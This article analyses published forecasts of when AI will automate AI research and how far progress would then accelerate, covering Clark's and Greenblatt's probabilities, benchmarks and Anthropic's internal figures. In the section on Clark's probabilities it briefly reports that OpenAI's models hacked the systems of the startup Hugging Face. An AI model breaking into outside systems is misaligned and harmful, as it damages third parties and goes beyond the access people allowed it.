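# Probabilities that safety researchers and AI lab staff give for automated AI research and a rapid speed-up

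## What the probabilities refer to

AI research automation is the use of AI systems to build better AI systems. Leading AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, already hand much of their programming to AI. Some of their employees, along with independent forecasters and AI safety researchers, have published estimates of how soon AI will do the rest of the work and how sharply AI progress would then speed up. Such an estimate is a credence, which is how probable a person believes a claim to be. Most of the published credences are percentages with a year attached, but they often concern different events, so they are harder to compare than they look.

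### How AI research could speed itself up

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), trace AI progress to two sources. Developers can train a model with more computing power ("compute") and more data, as with GPT-3, which was essentially a scaled-up GPT-2. They can also improve the software, which here means everything except the hardware: the model's structure, the training algorithm, the choice of training data, and the tools around the finished model.

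Work on software follows a cycle. A researcher has an idea, say that a different mix of training data will make a model better at mathematics. Someone writes the code, tries the change on a small model, reads the results and decides what to test next. Changes that do well in these tests go into the training run of a large model, which can last three months or more. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, argues in *Automating AI Research* (2026) that most of this work is unglamorous engineering, in which teams scale up a system that works, fix what breaks and scale it up again. Ideas as important as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, are rare, and Clark concedes that AI cannot yet invent them.

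One of the main things forecasters disagree about is how much of the work is routine. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, ran his own trials for *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*. On large programming projects where the AI could easily test its own output, it completed what looked to him like 3 to 12 months of useful human work. When he set AI to work on small safety research projects, its biggest obstacle was poor judgement. It lacked what forecasters call research taste, the ability to choose which ideas and experiments are worth pursuing.

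If AI did acquire the whole set of skills, its contribution could compound. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which AI systems enlarge the research workforce, and the larger workforce produces better AI systems, which enlarge it again. The paper estimates the size of this workforce by dividing the number of tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) that OpenAI has enough compute to generate per day, about 10 trillion, by the number needed for one researcher's working day. It puts the latter at about 500,000, which is how many tokens models produced in runs of up to eight hours on one benchmark of AI research tasks. The result is 20 million researcher-equivalents, with a margin of error from 2 million to 200 million, compared with the thousands of researchers whom frontier companies now employ.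 The estimate assumes that expert-level AI costs about as much to run as current systems and that all the compute goes to research, including what now serves customers.

Better software can be used in research almost immediately, whereas better chips must first be manufactured, so much of the debate concerns a software intelligence explosion, a rapid, self-reinforcing rise in AI capability that comes from better software without more chips. Chan and colleagues list four things that could prevent it. Discoveries get harder as researchers use up the easy ones. Experiments need compute and training needs data, and these may not grow as fast as the workforce. Some tasks may be hard to automate and hold up all the others. Finally, adding researchers does not shorten a training run. Models of the process use a single number, r, the returns to research effort, to compare the growth of the workforce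 with the rising difficulty of discoveries. In these models, full automation makes progress accelerate when r is above 1.

### Automation and speed-up are separate events

Some published figures give the probability that AI research will be automated by a certain date. Others give the probability of a rapid speed-up, assuming that automation has happened, and a third group gives the probability that both happen by a certain date. These are distinct because someone can be nearly certain that AI will take over AI research and still expect little acceleration, on the grounds that the AI researchers will have to wait for compute.

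Suppose a forecaster gives 40% to full automation of AI research by the end of 2030, and 50% to a rapid speed-up if automation happens by then. Her probability for both is 0.4 × 0.5, or 20%. A headline could fairly attribute any of these three figures to her, but each would give readers a different idea of what she believes.

The 20% is her probability for both events by the end of 2030 only if the speed-up also follows by that date. If she thinks that in half of the cases where it follows, it comes later because automation arrives in the last months of the period, her probability for both by the end of 2030 is 10%. The 20% also leaves out rapid speed-ups from other causes, such as companies spending far more on chips, or AI doing most but not all of the research. If she gives a 5% chance of a speed-up in the 60% of cases without full automation, that adds 3 percentage points to her probability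 for a rapid speed-up from any cause.

Press coverage can blur the distinction between automated AI research and a rapid speed-up. In May 2026, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) used the headline "Intelligence explosion" for a report on Clark's probability that a model will fully train its successor. That probability does not cover how fast progress would be afterwards. Researchers who study the subject tend to keep the two questions separate. For example, *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) treats both the extent of automation and its ultimate effects as uncertain, and proposes separate measurements of each.

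A conditional probability also depends on its condition. METR (2025), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, ran a small survey with the Forecasting Research Institute. The survey asked about the same acceleration with no condition, assuming that AI beats human researchers at month-long projects, and assuming that a panel of experts agrees AI can replace human researchers. Neither assumption is quite full automation, so none of the answers can directly replace the invented forecaster's 50%.

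### Milestones of automation

Forecasting "automation" requires a threshold for what counts. *When AI Builds AI*, a workshop report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), applies the word to any use of AI that accelerates AI research. By that standard, automation has already happened. OpenAI reports that by mid-August 2026 its median researcher, ranked by use of AI agents, was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices it charges customers. Forecasters mean something more demanding, and they mostly define it by what would happen if the humans left.

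Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster at METR, built a scale on this idea in a post on Planned Obsolescence. The lowest level is adequacy, where AI could make at least some progress with no humans involved. Farming has never reached adequacy, because even though yields would collapse without tractors, the tractors still need people to run them. Cotra thinks AI research is close to reaching it.

**AI research parity** comes next on her scale. A company has reached it when firing all its human researchers would slow it less than going back to the AI of 2020. This is weaker than it sounds, because a company at parity may still need its researchers. People and machines complement each other, so the two losses need not add up to 100%. A company that would lose 60% of its pace without the humans and 80% with the AI of 2020 has reached parity.

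Clark's milestone is **a model that can train its own successor**. The model must be a frontier model, one that matches the best available, and must do this without human involvement, which appears stricter than parity. But he sets no minimum speed. He expects that even fairly uncreative AI could advance itself, only more slowly than AI with original ideas. A model that built its successor very slowly would meet his definition but might fall short of parity, so this milestone's place in the order is debatable.

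**Full automation** means that AI systems do all the work of developing better AI. Greenblatt's test is that firing every human would slow progress by only about 5%. In an earlier set of predictions, Cotra used the term for a slowdown of less than 25%, a threshold she called "pretty arbitrary" and now places somewhat above parity. She warns that for people who expect powerful AI within a few years, changing the definition can double or triple the median forecast. But Greenblatt's probabilities for parity and for full automation by the end of 2028 differ by only about four percentage points, presumably because he expects full automation to follow soon after parity. The top of Cotra's scale is supremacy, where removing the humans would make progress faster.

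Some probabilities refer to **AI better than top experts at nearly everything**, not only at AI research. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) calls this TED-AI, for top-human-expert-dominating AI, and defines it as a system at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Greenblatt also uses the label but worries that the definition is weaker than its inventors intended, and he adds the requirement that the AI beat human experts in every important field of research that people can do remotely. The *AI Futures Model* also has an earlier milestone, the Automated Coder, which replaces a company's entire coding staff. It can arrive while humans still choose the experiments, so a forecast for it is not a forecast of full automation.

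These thresholds come with two assumptions that are rarely quoted. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that runs a podcast, Greenblatt gave his probability that the capability will exist, whether or not the company that has it fully deploys it. His written forecasts allow for ordinary regulation but mostly leave out aggressive government action to slow AI development.

### Measures of speed-up

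The most intuitive measure is **years of progress in one year**, meaning how many years of AI progress at the recent pace happen in one calendar year. At a value of ten, what now takes a year would take about five weeks. Chan and colleagues define an intelligence explosion more loosely, as years of advances compressed into months or less, and acknowledge that a precise definition is tricky. Two years of progress in eleven months would fit this definition, although that is only slightly more than double the recent pace.

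The usual unit for counting years of progress is **effective compute**, the computing power that would be needed to match a model's ability using older algorithms. If a new model uses twice the compute of an old one, and its algorithms need half as much compute for the same result, effective compute has risen fourfold. Large changes are expressed in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, so a thousandfold rise is three orders of magnitude. It is hard to decide when two very different models are equally able. METR's survey left this to a hypothetical panel of experts, who would judge the models' relative economic value.

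That survey also gives the most exact definition of a **threefold pace**: a two-year period before 2029 in which effective compute grows by at least the same factor as it did over the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. For example, if effective compute grew tenfold a year over those six years, it grew a millionfold in total. A threefold pace would fit that growth into two years, which means a thousandfold increase each year rather than three times as much compute.

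The details of the definition affect the probability. A two-year period that ends before 2029 has to begin by the start of 2027, so if the pace didn't triple until 2028, it would be too late to count. METR's introduction describes the event differently, as every year bringing as much improvement as the three years from before ChatGPT to GPT-5. Anyone who thinks progress was already faster after 2024 than before will find the formal definition easier to satisfy. Effective compute includes hardware, so a company could in principle meet the formal definition partly by buying chips, without a software intelligence explosion.

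In *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration*, Greenblatt uses another measure, the speed-up of labour, which is easily confused with the speed-up of progress. He describes AI that is as useful to a company as having its employees work five times faster. Progress would not necessarily be five times faster, because research needs more than labour. Instead of using units of progress, the AI Futures Project asks how long it takes to get from one milestone to another, for instance whether superintelligence follows the Automated Coder within one year or within three.

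### Probabilities, median dates, targets and words

A median date is the date by which a forecaster thinks an event is as likely as not to have happened. It fixes only one point on the forecaster's probability curve, so two people can share a median of 2032 while one gives the event a 5% chance by 2028 and the other 30%. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) gives a result in this form, and readers can't infer a probability for 2028 from the title. The form of the question can also change the answer. The AI Futures Project points to a 2023 survey of AI academics in which answers differed hugely depending on whether the organisers asked for the probability of a milestone by a given year or for the year that matched a given probability.

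Clark cites OpenAI's stated goal of having an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026 as a sign of where the industry is heading. OpenAI gave no probability of reaching that goal, and an intern would fall well short of full automation.

Words such as "likely" are too imprecise to compare. Clark gives a figure, "60%+", alongside "likely chance". But METR summed up two groups' views on a threefold pace as "plausible but unlikely", although the median probability was 20% in one group and 8% in the other.

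Readers also make an error when they subtract one median date from another to find out how fast a forecaster expects AI to progress. Greenblatt's median dates for AI research parity and for AI that beats top experts are about 3.5 years apart, but his median for the time between the two events is around 1.75 years if parity comes before 2035.

The figures are consistent because each stage will probably be short but could take very long. Suppose that parity has a 60% chance of taking one year and a 40% chance of taking ten, and that the next milestone then takes one year or ten with the same odds, independently. The median for each stage is one year. Both stages are short in only 36% of cases (0.6 × 0.6). In another 48%, exactly one stage is long and the second milestone arrives after eleven years, so its median arrival time is eleven years. The two median dates are therefore ten years apart,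 although the median wait between the events is one year.

Real forecasts have tails like this. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project puts his 10th percentile five years before his median and his 90th more than fifty years after it. Greenblatt adds that the stages are probably not independent. If parity arrived in mid-2028, he would expect a shorter wait for AI that beats top experts than if it arrived later.

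## Forecasts by employees of AI companies

Jack Clark has made the clearest forecast by a current employee of a frontier AI company. In his newsletter, Import AI, on 4 May 2026, he gave about a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 a frontier model will be able to train its own successor without human involvement, and a 30% chance for 2027. Other company leaders have mostly announced targets or made predictions without probabilities.

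### Clark's probabilities

Clark described his view as reluctant and based it mainly on public information, such as research papers and released products. He did not expect the event in 2026, so his 30% for 2027 is roughly the probability that it happens by the end of that year. On this reading, he gives another 30% to 2028 and the remaining 40% to later dates or never. If 2027 ends without such a model, his figures imply a 43% chance (30/70) of one in 2028.

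Clark seems to expect the odds to drop after that. If no model can train its successor by the end of 2028, he wrote, this will reveal "some fundamental deficiency within the current technological paradigm", and people will have to invent a way past it. But the delay could have another cause. Frontier models are expensive and take the hard work of many people, as Clark points out, so a company might keep its staff in charge of a training run even if a model could manage it alone.

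Companies could also slow down on purpose. Ghaffary reported in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's, Sam Altman, both urged a slower pace in September 2026. OpenAI had by then paused some training after finding that its models had hacked the systems of Hugging Face, a startup. If such caution lasts, 2028 could pass without a self-training model, and the limits of current methods would have little to do with it.

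Clark describes the event slightly differently in each statement. In the essay, the model has to be able to train "a successor version of itself". Speaking to Axios, he described a system that could respond to a request for a better version of itself, so the successor must also be an improvement. In a post on X he called the event "recursive self-improvement". That term usually suggests many generations of models, each better at AI research than the last, whereas a model could meet the essay's definition by training one successor. If the model only follows the methods its makers already use, that successor may be no better than the one they would have trained themselves.

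Clark told Axios that the current trend will, if anything, accelerate, but in the essay he calls the period after full automation nearly impossible to forecast. He has not given a figure for how fast AI would improve in that period.

### The benchmarks behind the forecast

Clark spends most of the essay on benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for measuring what AI systems can do. He acknowledges that every benchmark has flaws and puts his weight on the trend across all of them. These are his main figures:

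| Measure | What the AI has to do | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench | Fix reported problems in real software projects | About 2% (late 2023) | 93.9% (Claude Mythos Preview) |
| METR's time horizon | Complete tasks of a given length half the time | About 30 seconds (2022) | About 12 hours (2026) |
| CORE-Bench | Run the code of a published study and answer questions about the output | About 21.5% (September 2024) | 95.5% (December 2025) |
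| MLE-Bench | Compete in 75 machine-learning contests | 16.9% (October 2024) | 64.4% (February 2026) |
| PostTrainBench | Train a small model to do better on a chosen test | None given | 25% to 28%, against 51% for human teams (2026) |
| Anthropic's training task | Make a small training program run faster | 2.9 times faster (May 2025) | 52 times faster (April 2026) |

The SWE-Bench result is the weakest of these, although Clark calls the benchmark a reliable proxy for coding ability. Ten weeks before his essay, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a 500-problem version it had created in 2024 to weed out faulty problems. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons. First, software engineers audited 138 problems that an earlier OpenAI model had not solved consistently and found that 59.4%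 had flaws that made them extremely difficult or impossible. One problem required a function with a particular name that its description never mentioned. Second, every frontier model that OpenAI examined could reproduce details of some problems or their official solutions, which means the models had seen them in training.

The audit makes very high scores suspicious. About 82 problems, or 16% of the set, are flawed, so a model that solved all the sound problems and no others would score about 84%. The 93.9% that Clark cites is probably a score on SWE-bench Verified, the version companies have usually reported. If so, the model passed the tests for around 50 flawed problems, which even an excellent programmer should fail without guessing well or remembering the answers. The 2% from 2023 must come from the original benchmark, because the Verified version did not exist yet, so part of the rise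 between the two scores comes from the change of problems. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* now carries the label "Flawed".

Clark reports that the vast majority of people he meets at frontier companies and around Silicon Valley now code entirely through AI systems. This is better evidence of AI's programming ability than the points above, which don't show that AI is bad at programming.

The time horizons are more informative about independent work. They rose from 30 seconds to 12 hours in roughly four years, which is about ten and a half doublings, or one every four to five months. Clark also cites Ajeya Cotra's view that it is not unreasonable to expect about 100 hours by the end of 2026, which would take about three more doublings. He argues that many of an AI researcher's tasks, such as cleaning data and launching experiments, are already within reach of AI systems because they take a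 person only a few hours.

But the horizon is the task length at which the AI fails half the time, so Clark overstates his figure when he says AI can be trusted to work independently on tasks of tens of hours. A project of five tasks in a row, each with a 50% chance of success, would succeed about 3% of the time if nobody caught the errors. An AI that recognises a failed step and repeats it can do far better, so its ability to judge its own work also matters.

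The other four measures concern AI research more directly, but each leaves out part of the job. Clark discusses CORE-Bench under the heading of implementing entire scientific papers, although the AI starts with the researchers' code and has to get it running and find the answers in the results. In MLE-Bench, the organisers of each contest have already chosen the problem, the data and the measure of success.

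The task in PostTrainBench comes closest to training a successor. The AI further trains a small model, with at most 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), to raise its score on one benchmark. The human score of 51% is for the versions that the models' developers released. This comparison favours the AI in one respect, because it can concentrate on a single test while the developers wanted a model that was good at many things. Even so, the AI scores only about half as high.

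Speed-ups rose most steeply on Anthropic's task, from an average of 2.9 times with Claude Opus 4 to 16.5 times six months later, then 30 and 52 times with the next two models that Clark lists. He adds that a human researcher would need four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up. The figure of 52 is the speed-up of one small training program on ordinary processors, not of AI research as a whole. The AI can also find out at once whether a change has helped by timing the program, but most decisions about what to research can't be checked that quickly.

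### Whether AI research is mostly engineering

Clark bases his forecast of full automation on these results and on his view that most AI research is engineering. He quotes Thomas Edison's remark that genius is 1% inspiration and 99% perspiration. He concludes that AI can already automate much, perhaps all, of AI engineering, but that it is not yet clear how much of AI research it can automate.

He thinks that uncreative systems could improve themselves, but he gives only a 30% probability for 2027 because he thinks progress needs some creativity, which AI has not yet shown in a major way. If uncreative AI were enough, the engineering evidence would support a higher figure for 2027. Otherwise, the forecast for 2028 depends on when AI becomes creative, which the benchmarks do little to show.

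Clark acknowledges that his evidence of AI creativity is thin. Mathematicians used a Gemini model on about 700 of Paul Erdős's problems and got 13 solutions, one of which they considered interesting. Clark also mentions Move 37, a famously surprising move by the Go program AlphaGo. He writes that ten years later no comparable insight has replaced it as the standard example, which he counts as weak evidence against his own view. The doubling of his probability between 2027 and 2028 therefore depends largely on his expectation that creativity will come with further scaling.

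Herbie Bradley, an AI researcher who writes the blog AI Pathways, objected to this step. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans*, he thinks Clark's evidence points to AI taking over the work of junior research scientists, but doubts that it extends to research taste or to building a long-term research agenda in which one breakthrough leads to the next. He thinks most of Clark's benchmarks could reach 100% while people still decided what to work on. However, he also argues that software engineering as a whole demands more skill at the top end than AI research in the narrow sense.

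A few months after the essay, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) published *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, which tested how well AI handles the less routine parts of research. They took two papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public. They gave each paper's central question to an AI agent, a system that plans and carries out a long task by itself, and asked it to write a paper worthy of a top conference. The agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on running the model, and further computing power for experiments. It also had access to the web, but could not look up the original findings because they were unpublished. The researchers who wrote each original paper, and had spent months on the same question, then graded the agent's paper.

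The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the authors rejected both papers, with overall marks of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents began with research directions similar to those of the human authors, but dismissed them after testing them on small datasets that they had picked by hand or generated artificially. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours and never fundamentally changed course afterwards. They finished with time left and more than half of the $3,000 unspent, although their papers did not meet their own standard for success.

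Kirgis and colleagues had also told the agents to get feedback from AI reviewers. These reviewers spotted many of the problems that the human authors later raised, and they never recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats to their existing findings.

These failures don't fit neatly into Clark's division between routine engineering and rare inspiration. The agents' highest mark on any criterion was 3 out of 4, which one paper received for originality. They lacked the more ordinary judgement to see that a dataset was too small to settle the question or that it was time to start again. Researchers need this judgement every week, even if they never invent anything like the transformer. If most AI research depends on it, then the share that AI cannot yet do is larger than the 1% Clark attributes to inspiration.

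Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written what they were reading. They may also have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge these problems and have released material from the experiment so that other experts can judge it. They repeated the test on one of the questions with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different supporting software, and saw nearly all the same failures. They plan further runs with newer models, including Claude Opus 5. The result is little evidence of what models will do by the end of 2028, though it shows that in mid-2026 they were much better at the engineering than at the rest of the research.

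Clark could reasonably reply that a model does not need to write conference papers to train its successor, and that many improvements to AI systems come with a score that a computer can check. AI already does very well on such tasks. Kirgis and colleagues list several experiments in which agents beat human experts, for example at speeding up the training of small language models. They also mention OpenAI's claim in July 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped with the later stages of training a smaller model and saved the company's researchers several weeks, although the claim does not appear in the 81-page document on the models' safety and abilities. Such help is still some way short of the demonstration Clark expects within a year or two of his essay, in which a model below the frontier trains its successor from start to finish.

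CORE-Bench, MLE-Bench and PostTrainBench all use automatically scored tasks of this kind. Clark and his critics therefore disagree more about how much of a frontier company's work resembles the benchmarks than about the benchmark results.

### Anthropic's measurements of its own research

Anthropic has since published figures on how much of this work its own AI does. It rates research and engineering tasks on a scale from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works with no human in the loop. The two levels that matter most at present are AL3 and AL4. Raj, in *AI is now building AI*, explains that at AL3 AI "collaborates", doing large chunks of the work under close human direction, and at AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

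In August 2026, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above. That share includes the 26%, so at least 64% was at AL3, where Claude does a lot of the work but a person directs it closely. No area Anthropic measured had reached AL5. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, an AI at AL5 would identify a problem, decide how to solve it, and develop, test and deploy the solution without human involvement. Clark's forecast requires something like AL5 across the whole process of training a model.

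If the rise from under 1% to 26% in six months continued at the same pace, Claude would lead nearly everything within a year or two. The arrival of AL5 is harder to predict. A person gives fewer instructions when a task moves from AL3 to AL4, but at AL5 nobody chooses the problem or checks the result. Kirgis and colleagues' agents did badly when they had to judge whether their own work was good enough.

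So far, AI's larger role has had a moderate effect on the pace of research. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that Anthropic, in its August risk assessment, described its research as significantly faster because of AI but did not yet believe it was twice as fast as it would be without AI. By then Claude was writing a large majority of the code that went into the company's products and internal systems. About 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, as Raj notes, so running a huge number of agents is not enough by itself to speed up research dramatically.

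The 26% and the modest speed-up can both be right. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and the other 74% took as long as before, the whole would take 74% of the time, and research would go about 1.35 times as fast. Real savings are more spread out, since Claude also helps with most of the remaining work, but the tasks that AI speeds up least still limit the overall pace, a pattern engineers call Amdahl's law. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes one such task at Anthropic, where Claude produces so much code that human review has become the bottleneck.

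Clark could be right about automation by 2028 even if the speed-up before then is small, because the bottlenecks might disappear only when AI can do the last human tasks. For the same reason, a modest speed-up in 2026 is weak evidence against a rapid one after full automation, but stronger evidence against the idea that runaway progress has already begun.

All these numbers come from Anthropic. Mint reports that the company built the index from internal work records, including Slack messages, which outsiders cannot see. In an earlier review, METR (2026) examined what Anthropic's February 2026 risk report said about automated research. It recommended changes to the company's surveys of how staff use its models, including a larger sample, different framing and more finely graded answers. Based on the report's evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion that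 the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low. It accepted the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model. Ghaffary reports that Anthropic now plans to give outside evaluators access to internal data comparable to what its employees have. The evaluators could then check the index directly.

### Predictions in words and targets

Anthropic's official publications are more guarded than Clark's essay. *When AI builds itself*, which Clark co-wrote and the company published in June 2026, states that AI systems capable of designing and developing their own successors are not here yet and are "not inevitable", but could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for. This statement is compatible with both a 20% and an 80% probability of such systems by 2028.

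The same publication describes three possible futures without giving odds for them. According to The Decoder's summary, the trend stalls in the first, perhaps because of energy or chip shortages. Anthropic considers this unlikely because it sees no sign of progress flattening. In the second, AI keeps making people more productive while humans decide the direction, so a company of 100 could do the work of 10,000 or more. The third is full recursive self-improvement. Anthropic places itself in the second for now.

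This middle scenario casts doubt on Clark's claim that a missed forecast would reveal a fundamental deficiency in the technology. His forecast would fail if humans were still setting the direction of AI research at the end of 2028. But AI might by then be doing the work of tens of thousands of people at each company, and few observers would call such a technology fundamentally deficient.

Axios calls Anthropic's warnings partly "a positioning play", since the company has built its brand on being the responsible developer. This is a reason to be cautious about any figure from a company's staff, who may also hold shares in it. The concern applies less to Clark's essay than to Anthropic's internal figures, because most of his evidence is public and others can check it, as OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified shows.

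In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei wrote that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry". This is stronger language than his company's official post used, but it is no easier to turn into a number. He cannot have meant the event to which Clark gave 60%, because five days later Anthropic reported that Claude did none of the measured work fully autonomously. Amodei was presumably referring to AI speeding up the people who build it, so his statement does not imply a 100% probability for Clark's event.

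OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, but it has not said how likely it thinks it is to meet that target. The target is not itself a forecast, since a company may pick a date it is confident of meeting or one it will probably miss, to motivate its staff. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had already reached its earlier goal of an AI research "intern", a system that handles well-defined tasks of a few days under human direction. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also co-signed a paper with Clark that month on where current trends lead, but signing a joint paper is not the same as giving a personal forecast.

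## Ryan Greenblatt's forecasts from 2025 to 2026

Unlike Clark, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research has repeatedly given figures, since early 2025, for both full automation and the speed-up that would follow it. Over roughly fourteen months, his probability of full automation by the end of 2028 went from 25% to about 15% and then to about 26%, while his estimate of the speed-up hardly changed.

### How his forecast for automation moved

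| When | What he was forecasting | By the end of 2028 | Further ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | AI able to automate AI research | 25% | 50% by the end of 2032 |
| August 2025 | AI able to automate AI research fully | About 15% | 45% by the end of 2032 |
| March 2026 | Full automation (firing every human slows progress by about 5%) | About 26% | No figure |
| March 2026 | AI research parity | 30% | Median of early 2031 |
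| August 2026 | Full automation | No figure | Around 2030 or 2031 |

The first figures come from Greenblatt's interview with 80,000 Hours. The host, Rob Wiblin, asked how likely it was that AI could "largely" automate AI research, or roughly automate a whole AI company, within about four years. Greenblatt later gave the same percentages as his estimates, at the start of 2025, for full automation. If he was answering Wiblin's weaker wording in the interview, his actual drop to 15% was a little smaller than ten points.

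He explained that drop in Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025). At the start of the year he had thought AI might advance very quickly, because companies were greatly expanding reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. In that case, models might have reached a time horizon of eight hours on METR's tasks by August. Progress was faster than the historical trend but did not jump sharply. The horizon had doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 over the longer run, and a one-off gain from OpenAI's o3 could explain the difference. When a reader objected that he was making too much of one disappointing release, Greenblatt replied on Redwood Research's blog that GPT-5 had only prompted the post and that most of the evidence came from the rest of the year.

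He also worked out what automation by the end of 2028 would require. AI would first have to complete month-long tasks 80% of the time by the start of 2028, which he thought about 25% likely. The length of task AI can complete at that success rate would have to double every 96 days, but he expected it to double every 170. He then allowed about two years for AI to take over all research engineering (building and running the experiments), and another three to eighteen months for the rest of the research. Even if AI met the first condition on time, he thought it unlikely to complete the remaining steps within a year. This route therefore has a probability of less than 12.5% (half of 25%), so part of his 15% must come from other routes, such as a sudden breakthrough.

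Greenblatt lowered his forecast for 2032 by only five points because the steady trend made it more reasonable to expect fast progress for many more years. He still lowered it because he gave more weight to the lack of acceleration.

Late in 2025, Greenblatt used the same trends to dispute a prediction by Anthropic, which had told the US government in March that it expected "powerful AI" by late 2026 or early 2027. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, he took this to mean AI that could fully or almost fully automate AI research and do most remote white-collar work. He put the chance of such AI by early 2027 at about 6%, and assumed that Anthropic meant a chance of about 50%.

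To make the disagreement testable before 2027, he outlined the steps that Anthropic's date would require. By September 2026, AI would have to make research engineers about five times as fast and complete most of the company's engineering tasks that would take a person many months. In its August 2026 assessment, Anthropic did not yet believe its research was going twice as fast. That assessment covers research as a whole rather than engineers specifically, but a fivefold gain for engineers would probably have shown up in it, so Greenblatt's scepticism about the date looks justified so far.

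Greenblatt nearly doubled his probability for 2028 in February and March 2026. He explained on Redwood Research's blog that new models from Anthropic and OpenAI had done better than he expected, and that their successors had done so again a few months later. He had also seen AI complete very large programming projects. He expected companies to use much more compute for training in 2026, and thought better supporting software would get more out of existing models.

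By then he put the doubling time for 2025 at about three and a half months, or roughly 107 days. This is much closer to the 96 days he had considered unlikely than to the 170 he had forecast for the following two years. In his earlier interview with 80,000 Hours, he had correctly predicted a doubling every two to four months over the coming year, but eight more months of evidence led him to forecast slower progress.

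Although Greenblatt's probability returned to 26%, his expected date for full automation moved earlier. In early 2025 his median was about the end of 2032. In August 2026, debating host Dwarkesh Patel in the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Ryan Greenblatt*, he expected full automation around 2030 or 2031. He gives about the same chance as before to automation by the end of 2028, but a much higher chance to the two or three years after that. Cotra's median for parity, early 2030, is about a year earlier than his.

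Greenblatt warns that his numbers are unstable. He moved "a moderate amount" towards later dates in one week shortly before publishing the 2026 forecast. He still gives 26% because he thinks rounding to the nearest 5% or 10% would make his forecasts slightly worse. He may be right, but his changes of about ten points in 2025 and again in 2026 are a better guide to the margin of error than the second digit.

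### Tasks that AI can check for itself

The programming projects that impressed Greenblatt all had results that an AI could test easily. The AI first writes a set of tests, then repeatedly changes the program, runs the tests and fixes what failed, for days if necessary. It can make many bad decisions and still succeed because the next round of tests will expose most of them.

In March 2026, Greenblatt estimated that the length at which public models could complete half of such tasks was somewhere between a month and several years of human work. He assumed that the tasks needed no new ideas and that the AI could spend about as much as a person would cost. He expected the range to reach years to decades by the end of 2026. For a 90% success rate, the length would still be closer to hours or days.

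Greenblatt had expected the time horizon on easily checked tasks to be about 4 times as long as on METR's tasks. He now thought it was about 20 times as long, and considered more than 100 times plausible. He put the horizon on typical tasks inside an AI company at a half or a third of METR's figure. By these estimates, the horizon is 40 to 60 times as long on easily checked tasks as on typical company tasks.

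Greenblatt raised his forecast partly because AI had progressed further than he expected on easily checked tasks. But because AI performs much better on those tasks than on others, its success on them is weaker evidence about everything else. He accepts that most AI research at companies is different because it requires either expensive experiments to test ideas or good judgement to choose them and interpret the results. The exceptions include building internal tools and writing a fast version of an experiment that someone has already specified exactly. If AI excelled only at tasks like these, he would expect a moderate speed-up before the company hit another bottleneck.

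One of his own trials shows the difference. He asked an AI to improve something in AI research that people had already optimised well. The result was easy to check, but the AI made only as much progress as a strong professional would make in a few days to a bit over a week. It was poor at finding ideas and choosing which to pursue, so it mostly made small adjustments. It also wasted hours waiting for experiments to finish.

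He thinks this kind of judgement is improving much more slowly than the ability to carry out long tasks. Outside the fields where companies use a lot of reinforcement learning, it seems to come mostly from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. Pretraining may be advancing two or three times more slowly than AI as a whole. He wrote that, at the current rate, AI is at least several years from using expensive experiments as efficiently as the best human researchers do. Automation by the end of 2028 therefore requires either faster progress in judgement or a way to rely on it less.

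By August 2026, Greenblatt was describing how companies could make faster progress by training AI on AI research. A company can give a model a small amount of compute, such as eight chips, and reward it based on how well it trains a tiny language model or image generator. The company can also hide a bug in the code for a training run and reward the model for finding it. Once the AI does real research for the company, each experiment that turns out well can become another training exercise.

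Greenblatt considers AI research better suited to this in some ways than mathematics, where AI has recently made rapid progress. A mathematician often can't tell how close an unfinished proof is to success, but a researcher who wants to halve the cost of training can see when a change has got halfway there. Improvements can also usually be combined, so an AI could achieve a lot through many modest discoveries. For example, ten changes that each made training 7% more efficient would together almost double its efficiency.

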